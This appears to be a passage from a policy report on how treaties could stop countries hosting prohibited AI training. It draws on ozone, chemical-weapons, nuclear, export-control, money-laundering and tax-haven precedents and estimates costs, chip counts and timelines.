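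Article 5 let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person delay their cuts by ten years. This did not satisfy India and China, which stayed out. Both used little of the chemicals at the time but expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators. They pointed out that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, and they feared having to buy expensive substitutes from Western companies.

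In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. It began with $160 million for three years and could receive up to $80 million more if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. They agreed to provide $540 million for 2021–23 and $965 million for 2024–26, the largest replenishment so far.

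By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol, the first treaty to achieve this. South Sudan, which is still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, joined the protocol within about six months of independence. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the protocol's limits to protect its exports.

### How much the trade ban contributed

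The ozone treaty also had advantages unrelated to trade rules. Barrett notes that ozone loss harms every country, that replacing the chemicals cost little compared with the skin cancer it prevented, and that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, the calculated benefits to some influential states would have justified their acting alone.

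These advantages explain why the United States and Europe acted. They explain less well why developing countries joined, since those countries could have gone on using old, cheap chemicals while others repaired the ozone layer. The order in which they joined suggests that money persuaded some and the trade ban persuaded others. India and China knew of the ban from 1987 but joined only after the promise of money. They had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so exclusion would have hurt them relatively little. South Korea, which depended on exporting cars, refrigerators and electronics, had more to lose from the ban and joined in 1992.

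Statistical studies also suggest that trade has some effect on participation. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that early members caused others to join because of the trade restriction. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) associates freer trade with faster ratification of the protocol's amendments. This association could arise partly because governments that favour international agreements in general both trade more freely and ratify sooner.

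Negotiators used the design again in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits HFCs, a group of gases that warm the climate. At least seventy countries have ratified it, the number required for its ban on trade with non-parties to take effect in 2033. According to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, this structure makes ratification worthwhile for every country, and the amendment won support from both parties in the US Senate. The long delay gives governments warning of the penalty and time to join before it applies.

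Much more money is at stake in AI than was in CFCs. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap by comparing sales with a company's value, but Nvidia's sales alone were about $130 billion in the financial year before he spoke, and they have grown quickly since. AI developers also lack a good equivalent of DuPont's position, because they can sell models below the threshold but have no replacement to offer customers who want the most powerful ones.

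### Chemical weapons and nuclear power

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade according to how dangerous a chemical is. Parties may not supply non-parties with the most dangerous group, which includes nerve agents. Since April 2000, the treaty has also banned trade with non-parties in a second group, which includes an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks. For a third group, which industry uses in large quantities, an importing non-party only has to certify that the chemicals are for peaceful purposes.

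These rules probably had the most influence in the United States. American chemical companies told the Senate that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out of the convention, and the Senate approved it in April 1997, five days before it took effect. The companies were campaigning for ratification, so they had reason to choose a high figure. The restrictions have not brought in the countries that stayed out for military reasons. Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed but did not ratify.

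The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies more on promised benefits. Under Article IV, states that renounce nuclear weapons keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agree to help each other with equipment, materials and knowledge. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs power, medicine and farming projects for developing members, but pays for most of them from voluntary contributions.

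Developing countries have long complained that the suppliers did not keep this promise. In 1974 India, which had never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of the most sensitive equipment, even to treaty members in good standing. They had a reasonable excuse, since the machines that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb. In 2008, however, the group exempted India from its main condition for nuclear trade. India thereby gained much of what loyal members had expected from joining, although it had stayed outside the treaty and built weapons.

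The promise to share peaceful AI could fail in the same way. A lawful model may become dangerous with further training, so suppliers would have a good security reason to withhold the help they had offered. A treaty could reduce this risk by listing the services members will receive, setting minimum amounts, and suspending some of the members' duties if the services don't arrive. It should also forbid any deal that gives a hold-out better terms than members get.

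### What an AI treaty could offer or withhold

MIRI proposes that members ban imports of AI services developed in countries outside the agreement, partly to stop careless companies from undercutting those that obey the rules. Trager and colleagues' certification plan relies on similar limits, which Scholefield and colleagues compare to the European Union's ban on AI systems that break its rules. Like the CFC ban, an import ban of this kind is credible because the members' own companies would want it.

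An import ban would do little direct harm to most possible hosts, which export no AI services, but it would hurt the developers renting chips there. If treaty members accounted for nine-tenths of the world's spending on AI, a developer that paid $360 million to rent chips in a haven would have to recover the money from the remaining tenth, so it would need a model good enough to earn $3.6 billion in an open market. The ban would also greatly reduce what developers could pay the host. If the possible $5 billion of hosting income fell by nine-tenths, a country with a one-in-twenty chance of attracting it would give up an expected $25 million by joining the treaty, instead of $250 million. The members could compensate all twenty candidates with a total of $500 million.

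The ozone negotiators had difficulty with goods made using CFCs, and goods made using prohibited AI would be harder to deal with. Members could ban a prohibited model and the services that run on it, but they could not realistically ban every drug, chip or piece of software designed with its help. A company could also resell the model's answers under another name from inside a member state. An import ban would not affect a developer that never meant to sell the model, such as a criminal group or a government that wants it for cyberattacks.

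Shared compute is the main reward on MIRI's list. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful purposes. At the $10 an hour that the Carnegie model assumes for a GB200 chip, a year's use of a thousand chips is worth about $88 million, so three years of access would cover the full $250 million. That is the market price, but a country with few engineers might have little use for so many chips. The offer would be more valuable to such a country if it included training and working services for its hospitals or schools. The supplier can also cut off access as soon as the country breaks its promise.

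MIRI also wants wealthier members to give lower-income states technical help and help pay their costs. This should be cheap for a country with no large cluster. An office of twenty officials to check building permits, electricity connections and chip imports might cost $2 million a year, or $40 million for twenty countries. Such help removes a reason for staying out but does not replace income from hosting developers, so by itself it would persuade only states that had little hope of attracting them.

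A share of AI revenue would come closest to replacing that income. Scholefield and colleagues report several proposals to distribute AI resources and technology to countries that are behind, and note that this may also appeal to leading countries that want more customers. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any exceptionally large profits. None of these proposals would pay a country specifically for refusing to host prohibited AI development, and MIRI's list of inducements doesn't include a revenue share.

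Each country would have to receive $15 million a year permanently for the payments to be worth $250 million at 6 per cent interest. Paying twenty countries would cost $300 million a year, which a 0.3 per cent levy on $100 billion of annual AI sales could raise.

Ecuador's experience shows how such a bargain can fail. In 2007 it offered not to drill for oil under part of the Yasuní rainforest if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from the oil. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and the government gave up the plan and allowed drilling. Barrett similarly argues that the ozone fund's payments to poor countries moved the difficulty from making rich countries cut their own emissions to making them pay. An automatic levy would therefore be safer than voluntary contributions, though each member's parliament would first have to accept it.

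### Whether world trade rules allow it

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate between each other's goods, and a ban aimed at countries outside a treaty discriminates in this way. Barrett thought the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions fairly obviously broke this principle. No country ever brought a case, and hardly any country still could, because every WTO member that is a state has joined the protocol.

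An AI treaty would start with many more possible complainants. AI services fall under a separate WTO agreement on services, which also prohibits discrimination but requires open markets only in sectors where a country has promised them. Many countries have made such promises for computer services. In 2005, Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against the American ban on foreign gambling websites. The judges accepted that a country may restrict services to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the same rule to its own companies, some of which appeared free to take bets on horse races online.

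Members of the AI treaty could lose a trade dispute on the same ground. MIRI's draft allows continued use of models above its threshold if they were trained before the agreement. If members kept selling those models at home while banning a similar new one from abroad, the host country could call the ban protectionist. Members would have a better defence if the ban depended on how a model was trained, regardless of where, and if non-parties that allowed inspections could keep trading. The United States won a dispute over shrimp imports in 2001 after making its rules to protect sea turtles more flexible and negotiating seriously with the exporting countries.

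WTO rules also make exceptions for national security. A panel decided in 2019 that governments may largely judge their own security interests, but that it could check whether there was a war or another emergency in international relations. It is uncertain whether a training run in a distant country would count as such an emergency. A Security Council resolution would remove most of this uncertainty, because the rules exempt measures that states take to meet their UN Charter obligations on peace and security.

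A small host would find it hard to enforce a WTO ruling in its favor. Antigua won the right to retaliate by $21 million a year but did not get the settlement it wanted. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing government can often leave a dispute unresolved by appealing. Large members could therefore probably restrict AI trade without much legal risk, but developing countries would have reason to resent the restrictions if the treaty offered them nothing in return. Barrett argues that sanctions are fair only against free riders, and that the ozone fund made the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions acceptable because poor countries did not have to pay for compliance themselves.

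### Whether payments reward threats

If members pay countries not to become havens, a government can earn more by looking like a future haven. It could pass a permissive AI law, announce a data-centre zone and wait for an offer. The Kyoto Protocol's carbon market created a similar incentive. Factories received credits for destroying HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits could earn them almost twice as much as the refrigerant, so they had a reason to make more refrigerant. Barrett cites an estimate that removing the gas directly would have cost under €100 million and saved €4.6 billion in credits.

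The Multilateral Fund avoided much of this by refusing to pay for converting factories built after July 1995. An AI treaty could set a similar date and exclude any law, zone or contract announced later from its payment calculations. It could also base payments on things that are expensive to fake, such as spare electricity, fast data connections and the number of chips already in the country. A government might still build a power station to qualify, but the station would be useful to the country anyway.

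Paying every country of a certain type the same amount would remove the reward for threats, since a country that threatened nobody would receive as much as one that did. But at $25 million each, paying a hundred countries instead of the twenty serious candidates would raise the cost from $500 million to $2.5 billion. The extra cost may be acceptable, because officials choosing the twenty could easily leave out the country that a developer would later pick.

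## Access to AI chips as a condition of membership

Payments and trade restrictions change what a country gains by hosting prohibited development. Withholding chips can make hosting it impossible, because hardly any likely host can produce advanced AI chips itself. Under conditional chip access, suppliers sell these chips only to states or operators that accept stated rules. Countries that join an agreement get hardware for lawful work. Staying out leaves a country with less to offer a developer that wants to relocate.

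### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and AMD, Google and Amazon design many of the others. None of these companies has its own chip factory, so they send their designs to contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC, a Taiwanese company that produces nearly all the leading AI chips outside China.

TSMC builds each chip from dozens of patterned layers on a disc of silicon. For every layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the material below. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, so the smallest features need extreme ultraviolet light, which has about a fourteenth of the wavelength of the light in older machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. It delivers a few dozen a year for roughly $200 million or more each, and buys their mirrors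 from Zeiss in Germany.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. AI chips do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers, so without these stacks they would be idle much of the time. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. The sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Belfield concludes that only five governments need to participate actively to control the chips: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Their rules could also be narrow, since the most advanced AI chips make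 up only about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Making a new chip requires all five suppliers, so any one of them could block production, and none could equip a haven alone. Finished chips are harder to control because any importer can resell them, so the large buyers would have to agree too. Taiwan could not join an ordinary treaty, for the same reason it could not join the ozone agreement, but it could again follow the rules through domestic law. The United States also claims authority over foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, which gives it some control over what TSMC sells.

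China is building its own supply chain for AI chips. It has no extreme-ultraviolet machines from ASML, so its main chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes Huawei's AI chips on older machines that must expose the finest layers several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype machine that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce, though Huawei announced its own version for its 2026 chips. In November 2026, the US government still saw a need for new rules against Chinese companies renting American chips abroad, which suggests that Chinese factories were not yet meeting domestic demand.

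### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan has three layers. Each state would regulate its own leading developers, requiring them to report large training runs in advance, assess the risks, protect their model files and submit to independent tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, would set common safeguards and check whether each state applied them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule for nuclear material. A state that failed the check could regain access by correcting its regulation.

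The agreement would develop in four stages. First, each chip would receive a unique identity in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Suppliers would then record who was responsible for each chip at every point, and auditors would check a random sample. Later, manufacturers would add security features to the chips, such as a way to verify their location. Members would cut off access to chips for states outside the scheme only in the fourth stage.

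Belfield expects members to want this last step. He argues that states with strict rules at home will not tolerate an insecure "compute haven", and asks why they would send advanced chips to a country that undercuts their security and their companies. These states would be better off if nobody sold to the haven, but a company that sells to it gets the whole profit and bears only a tiny part of the danger, and its government may value the jobs and the diplomatic favour. Suppliers' shared interest therefore needs to be backed by binding export licences.

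Belfield acknowledges that building these institutions may take "years or decades". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares that estimate with the pace of AI progress, which leaves less time than the builders of the nuclear regime had. Belfield also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing more compute. He concedes that there would be much less reason to adopt his plan if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to train well on scattered chips.

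### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new International AI Organization to check compliance. A few major countries could found it and agree on minimum standards. It would certify states, rather than companies or individual projects, based on their laws and whether they enforce them.

Members would ban goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also ban exports of specialised chips to that country. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest requiring countries to adopt both bans in order to be certified. A certified country that resold chips to an uncertified one could then lose its own certificate.

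The model for this approach comes from civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), international bodies in those fields monitor countries' rules and in some cases assess how well national authorities enforce them. The paper also proposes practical help for countries that struggle to meet AI standards, so that they too can gain access to advanced systems.

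Certifying a country takes far fewer inspectors than watching every data centre, but it gives less direct knowledge of how the chips are used. A country could have an excellent law and still contain a data centre that no inspector visits. Trager and his co-authors also exclude AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. A haven could exploit this exception by calling a foreign developer's training run a defence project, unless the treaty limited all training regardless of who ordered it.

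*Keep the Future Human* (2023) comes closer to doing that, because a state would get chips for accepting limits on what anyone may compute, rather than for having an adequate regulator as in the other two plans. An international agency and its member states would agree on the limits, which would become law in each member state, and chips would report their use directly to the agency. Members would restrict exports of high-end hardware to non-members and give new members technical support.

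### What the United States has tried

Conditional access to sensitive technology is older than the AI boom. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) traces it to an American programme of 2007 under which approved buyers, initially in China, who accepted monitoring could receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In 2024 the United States extended the programme to foreign data centres. The news site Transformer reported around that time that G42, an Emirati AI company, had promised to cut ties with Chinese suppliers, and that Saudi Arabia was limiting its dealings with Chinese firms.

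The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Most other countries were each limited to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though trusted operators could get more. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a bargain in which buyers that accepted safety and security measures would receive the chips they needed for large-scale training. The rule also restricted exports of the files of the most powerful models.

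Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports protests from the industry and from American partners and allies. The rule had placed several friendly countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, in the middle group.

The United States turned to deals with individual countries. President Trump toured the Gulf that month and agreed to cooperate with the United Arab Emirates on AI and semiconductors. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

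The Emirates obtained much better terms in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies import advanced chips without a licence. Government-owned corporations do not qualify automatically. When companies apply for approval, BIS considers their compliance record and American security and foreign policy. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* lists the approved companies as including G42 and American firms such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia.

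The United States had meanwhile loosened its controls on chip exports to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that export licenses would be denied with case-by-case review for some chips. According to the Federal Register, a maker may ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it ships for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen customers who use the chips remotely.

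### The rules at the end of 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule and replaced it with a control on rented computing. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop remote access from defeating the limits on physical shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators can't avoid the licence requirement by splitting the work among linked sites.

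The control still applies after chips are delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator that later starts renting installed chips to a restricted customer needs permission for the change of use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of restricted companies. If a data centre will not explain how it checks its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use.

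Exports of advanced chips to about 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters can still ship chips to their own operations in these five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from their countries or blacklist companies, which is the closest American policy comes to penalising countries for being havens.

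These checks depend mainly on records of owners, customers and shipments. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would also require advanced chips to verify their location. A chip can do this by responding to signals from computers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. Malaysia has chosen a simpler method. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports.

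### Why diversion rules don't stop dangerous development

Suppose a British company wants to rent 25,000 chips from an approved operator in Abu Dhabi for a training run that forty states have prohibited. The rules described above would not stop the run, because the operator may import the chips without a licence and its customer has no link to China or another embargoed country. An American company could carry out the same run in its own data centre in Malaysia, provided the exporter filed its reports.

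The assurances in the Gulf deals have the same purpose. They concern Chinese suppliers, theft and resale. The Emirati rule also sets a nationality test, under which the two Emirati AI companies on the approved list must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Mondaq reports similar guidance from May 2026, in which BIS confirmed that companies with Chinese headquarters need a licence for advanced chips even in a third country. American policy thus restricts who may own and use the chips, but does not limit how dangerous a model an acceptable owner may train with them.

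Much of the existing export control system could still serve a treaty. Exporters already have to investigate a data centre's customers, count linked sites together and obtain permission when chips change use. Governments could add prohibited development to the list of restricted uses, whatever the customer's nationality. They would have to reduce the current limit, though, because 750 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days at the speed assumed below, and a developer willing to wait longer could use fewer than half as many chips.

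They would also have to offer more certainty. In eighteen months, US rules on chip exports to the Emirates went from a national limit that never took effect, to individual approvals, to licence-free imports for a few chosen recipients. A government deciding whether to give up possible hosting income in exchange for chips would want to know that the supply would continue under the next American administration. A treaty could be a more credible guarantee than an export rule, which the Commerce Department can replace with immediate effect.

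### How long denial lasts

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 325 H100 chips running for 90 days, if each chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 990 × 10¹² operations a second and so does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. The chips would cost around $10 million at the 2025 price. A developer who could spend a year on the run would need only 80 chips.

Better algorithms reduce these numbers. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r every year, the number of chips after t years is 325 ÷ rᵗ. Sixteen chips, the size at which MIRI's draft begins to require registration, are then enough after

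t = ln(325 ÷ 16) ÷ ln r years.

| Yearly improvement | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 181 | 100 | 5.1 |
| 3-fold | 108 | 36 | 2.7 |
| 4-fold | 81 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 6-fold | 54 | 9 | 1.7 |

Published estimates cover most of this range. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with an uncertainty interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year. Sixfold is slightly above Ho's interval, so it is a cautious assumption for a treaty, though perhaps not the most likely rate.

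Small havens may benefit less than these averages suggest. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many individual improvements on small models and surveyed others in the literature. Together these improvements explained less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's figures imply for 2012 to 2023. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. If later advances also work best at large scale, a developer with 16 chips would have to wait longer than the table shows.

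A compute threshold would have to fall at the same speed to keep the same abilities out of reach. After three years, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ at the slowest rate in the table, 3.7 × 10²² at threefold and 4.6 × 10²¹ at sixfold. One H100 could perform the last amount in less than five months, and no export office can keep track of single chips. Denying access to chips works for longer against larger models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,500 chips for 90 days, and at threefold improvement it would be nearly seven years before 16 chips could produce the same result in that time.

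Withholding chips therefore delays a model at the 10²⁴ level by between two and five years, counting from the day the supply stops. Negotiators could use that time to agree on inspections and on research limits that slow the improvement itself. A government that began withholding chips only after a haven had appeared would already have lost part of that time.

### Chips already delivered

Belfield thinks chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon makes the last one obsolete, and a company without new chips can't compete at the frontier. Obsolescence matters less under a ban, when a permissive country only has to pass a fixed threshold and old chips are good enough.

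Existing chips also keep working for years. Meta described a 54-day stretch of training on 16,384 H100s in 2024 in which faulty chips and memory caused about 220 interruptions. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips a year at that rate. A haven with the same losses and no new supplies would still have three-quarters of its chips after three years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the new methods reached the haven, its remaining chips could then do work that would have required twenty times the original compute at the start.

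The Emirates, Malaysia and other candidates already have far more than 325 advanced chips each. Cutting off their supply would stop them from adding more but leave them with the chips they have. Chip access works better as a continuing reward, since a lawful data-centre industry needs new hardware every few years to keep its customers. A government that wanted one prohibited model, and cared little about the industry afterwards, would have less reason to fear losing supplies.

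### Rival suppliers and smuggling

A country that cannot buy American chips might buy Chinese ones. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Based on reported peak speed, about 400 of Huawei's 910C chips would match the 325 H100s, which is 0.2 per cent of even that low estimate. Matching the ten thousand H100s that could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a month would take about 6 per cent of it. China's chip shortage therefore would not prevent exports on this scale, and its government would have to refuse them.

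Belfield thinks the scheme would more likely start among American allies, without China. He says it would treat China better than the controls in place in 2024 did, because it would offer China a way to regain access to chips. But Chinese leaders might see any American-led chip agreement as a way for the United States to compete with China, and an obvious response would be to supply chips to the countries it excluded. Conditional access to chips can reliably keep third countries in compliance only if China joins the agreement as a supplier.

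Smuggling presents a similar problem of scale. In 2024 Belfield judged it relatively small and insignificant, which may have been reasonable for a contest between the United States and China. Epoch AI later found a $3 billion gap in the trade records between Malaysia and China. If all of it were smuggling, that would be about three hundred times the price of the 325 chips. Export controls can make a large cluster slower and more expensive to assemble, but they are much less likely to stop a determined buyer from getting a few hundred chips, and fewer chips are needed as algorithms improve.

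### A two-tier order

Belfield accepts that critics would call a chip agreement unfair for the same reasons they call the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair. In 2024 he expected large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access. The Emirates has since negotiated its way into the favoured group, but it has a trillion dollars invested in the United States, and a poor country such as Malawi could not do the same.

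The Diffusion Rule shows that such resentment can be politically effective. The resentment came partly from allies that did not want to host prohibited development but still disliked being placed in a lower tier. A treaty would cause less offence if every country, including the United States and China, had to pass the same test. A rule that exempts companies with American headquarters fails this standard because it treats the owner's nationality as proof of safety.

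Certification would also be hardest for countries with few officials, which are often those with the fewest chips. The treaty could let them buy small numbers without a certificate. An allowance of 100 chips per country would meet the needs of most universities and hospitals today, and a 10²⁴ FLOP training run on that many chips would take about ten months. If training became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about a month after two years. The allowance would then have to shrink, and researchers in poor countries would be the first to lose it, while certified countries could keep buying chips.

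## Blacklists, minimum taxes and inspections used against earlier havens

A chip agreement would put little pressure on a country that already has a few hundred suitable chips. Governments have sometimes acted against similar hold-outs without their consent. They have published lists of countries with weak banking laws, collected tax that low-tax countries had chosen not to charge, and inspected foreign ships that entered their ports.

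### How a blacklist works through banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. In June 2000 it published a list of fifteen countries and territories that it considered uncooperative, including Nauru, the Cayman Islands, Panama, Israel and Russia, and it added eight more in 2001. It removed Myanmar, the last of the 23, from the list in October 2006.

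The list worked mainly through private banks. A bank in a small country usually can't make dollar payments by itself, so it keeps an account with a large foreign bank, its correspondent, which passes the payments on. The correspondent earns very little from a small island's business, but it has to spend money checking payments from a suspect country and can be fined heavily for a mistake, so it may close the account. In late 1999, months before the first list, several large banks including Deutsche Bank stopped dollar payments to Nauru, Palau and Vanuatu.

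FATF now keeps two lists, a blacklist and a grey list. In October 2025 the blacklist contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to Legality Simplified's *FATF Updates List of High-Risk and Monitored Jurisdictions*. FATF's *grey list* (2026) covers countries that have promised to correct weaknesses by an agreed date. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 of them in June 2026. That month FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs.

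FATF does not ask banks to make extra checks on grey-listed countries, but national regulators pass the names on. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to consider the listing when they assess a customer's risk. The Bahamas was itself on the list of 2000.

### What listing changed

In 2009 the political scientist Jason Sharman argued that blacklists hurt countries even without sanctions, because banks and investors avoided the countries listed. He argued that this pressure led small states to pass laws they had resisted for years, but he doubted that the laws did much to reduce crime. The political scientist Julia Morse studied the lists that FATF has published since 2010. She found that listed countries were more likely than others to pass laws against financing terrorism that met FATF's standard, especially if they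 depended on international markets.

Estimates of the financial harm differ. Economists at the International Monetary Fund calculated in 2021 that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. An earlier study by Robert Kudrle found no consistent effect of blacklisting on banking in tax havens. Some customers may even prefer a listed country because they infer from the listing that its officials make few checks. A list of countries with permissive AI rules could likewise help a developer choose where to go.

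The United Arab Emirates shows how listing affects a rich financial centre that is also a likely AI host. FATF published a critical evaluation in April 2020, grey-listed the country in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024. In the meantime the government set up an office to coordinate reforms, imposed larger fines and prosecuted more money launderers. Foreign direct investment still rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to $31 billion in 2023, according to the UN. Russia had invaded Ukraine about a week before the listing, and wealthy Russians were moving money to Dubai, which may have masked some loss of other investment. The European Union was slower to accept the reforms and kept the Emirates on its own list until 2025.

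The Emirates worked hard to leave a list that had done it little visible harm, which suggests that listing can influence a country with global ambitions. But nearly four years passed between the critical evaluation and the country's removal from the list, twice as long as the Emirates needs to build a large data centre. A list of non-compliant AI hosts would therefore have to include a country as soon as it approved a suspicious site or refused an inspection, without waiting for a full review of its laws.

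Such a list would work through lenders, insurers and equipment suppliers as well as banks, because a large data centre costs billions of dollars and most operators borrow. It would most influence a country with a big lawful AI industry. A country with no such industry, or with a state fund that could pay for everything itself, would lose much less.

### Where the money went after the G20 crackdown

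In August 2009 France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information. The wealth manager of one of France's richest people then suggested moving $160 million from two undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had made no such agreement with France. Secret recordings of the conversation reached the newspapers, and the money went back to France.

Most depositors had no such publicity to worry about. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) examined how these depositors behaved. In April 2009 the G20, a group of the largest economies, had threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least twelve treaties on exchanging bank information. Within five days every haven had promised to sign, and by the end of the year they had concluded more than 300 treaties. Almost a third of these treaties were with other havens, and they counted towards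 the twelve but did nothing for the countries losing tax.

The Bank for International Settlements gave the economists Johannesen and Zucman confidential quarterly figures on who held deposits in 13 havens from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011, such as how much French residents kept in Switzerland. They compared the change in deposits after each treaty with the change between pairs of countries that had no treaty. On average, a treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 per cent. Some of the money belonged to companies with no reason to fear the treaties. If tax evaders owned half, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders withdrew about 22 per cent of their deposits.

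Very little of the money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2 per cent in every haven with which it had no treaty, but had no such effect in havens with which it already had one. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the required standard and lost 15 per cent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 per cent.

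Deposits that banks held with each other, which play no part in personal tax evasion, did not change in response to the treaties. A general decline in the more cooperative centres is therefore unlikely to explain the withdrawals. The evidence that money moved between havens is weaker, because the economists could no longer detect the movement after allowing for separate yearly changes in every country and every haven. The bank records also count an account as Panamanian if a Frenchman owns it through a Panamanian shell company.

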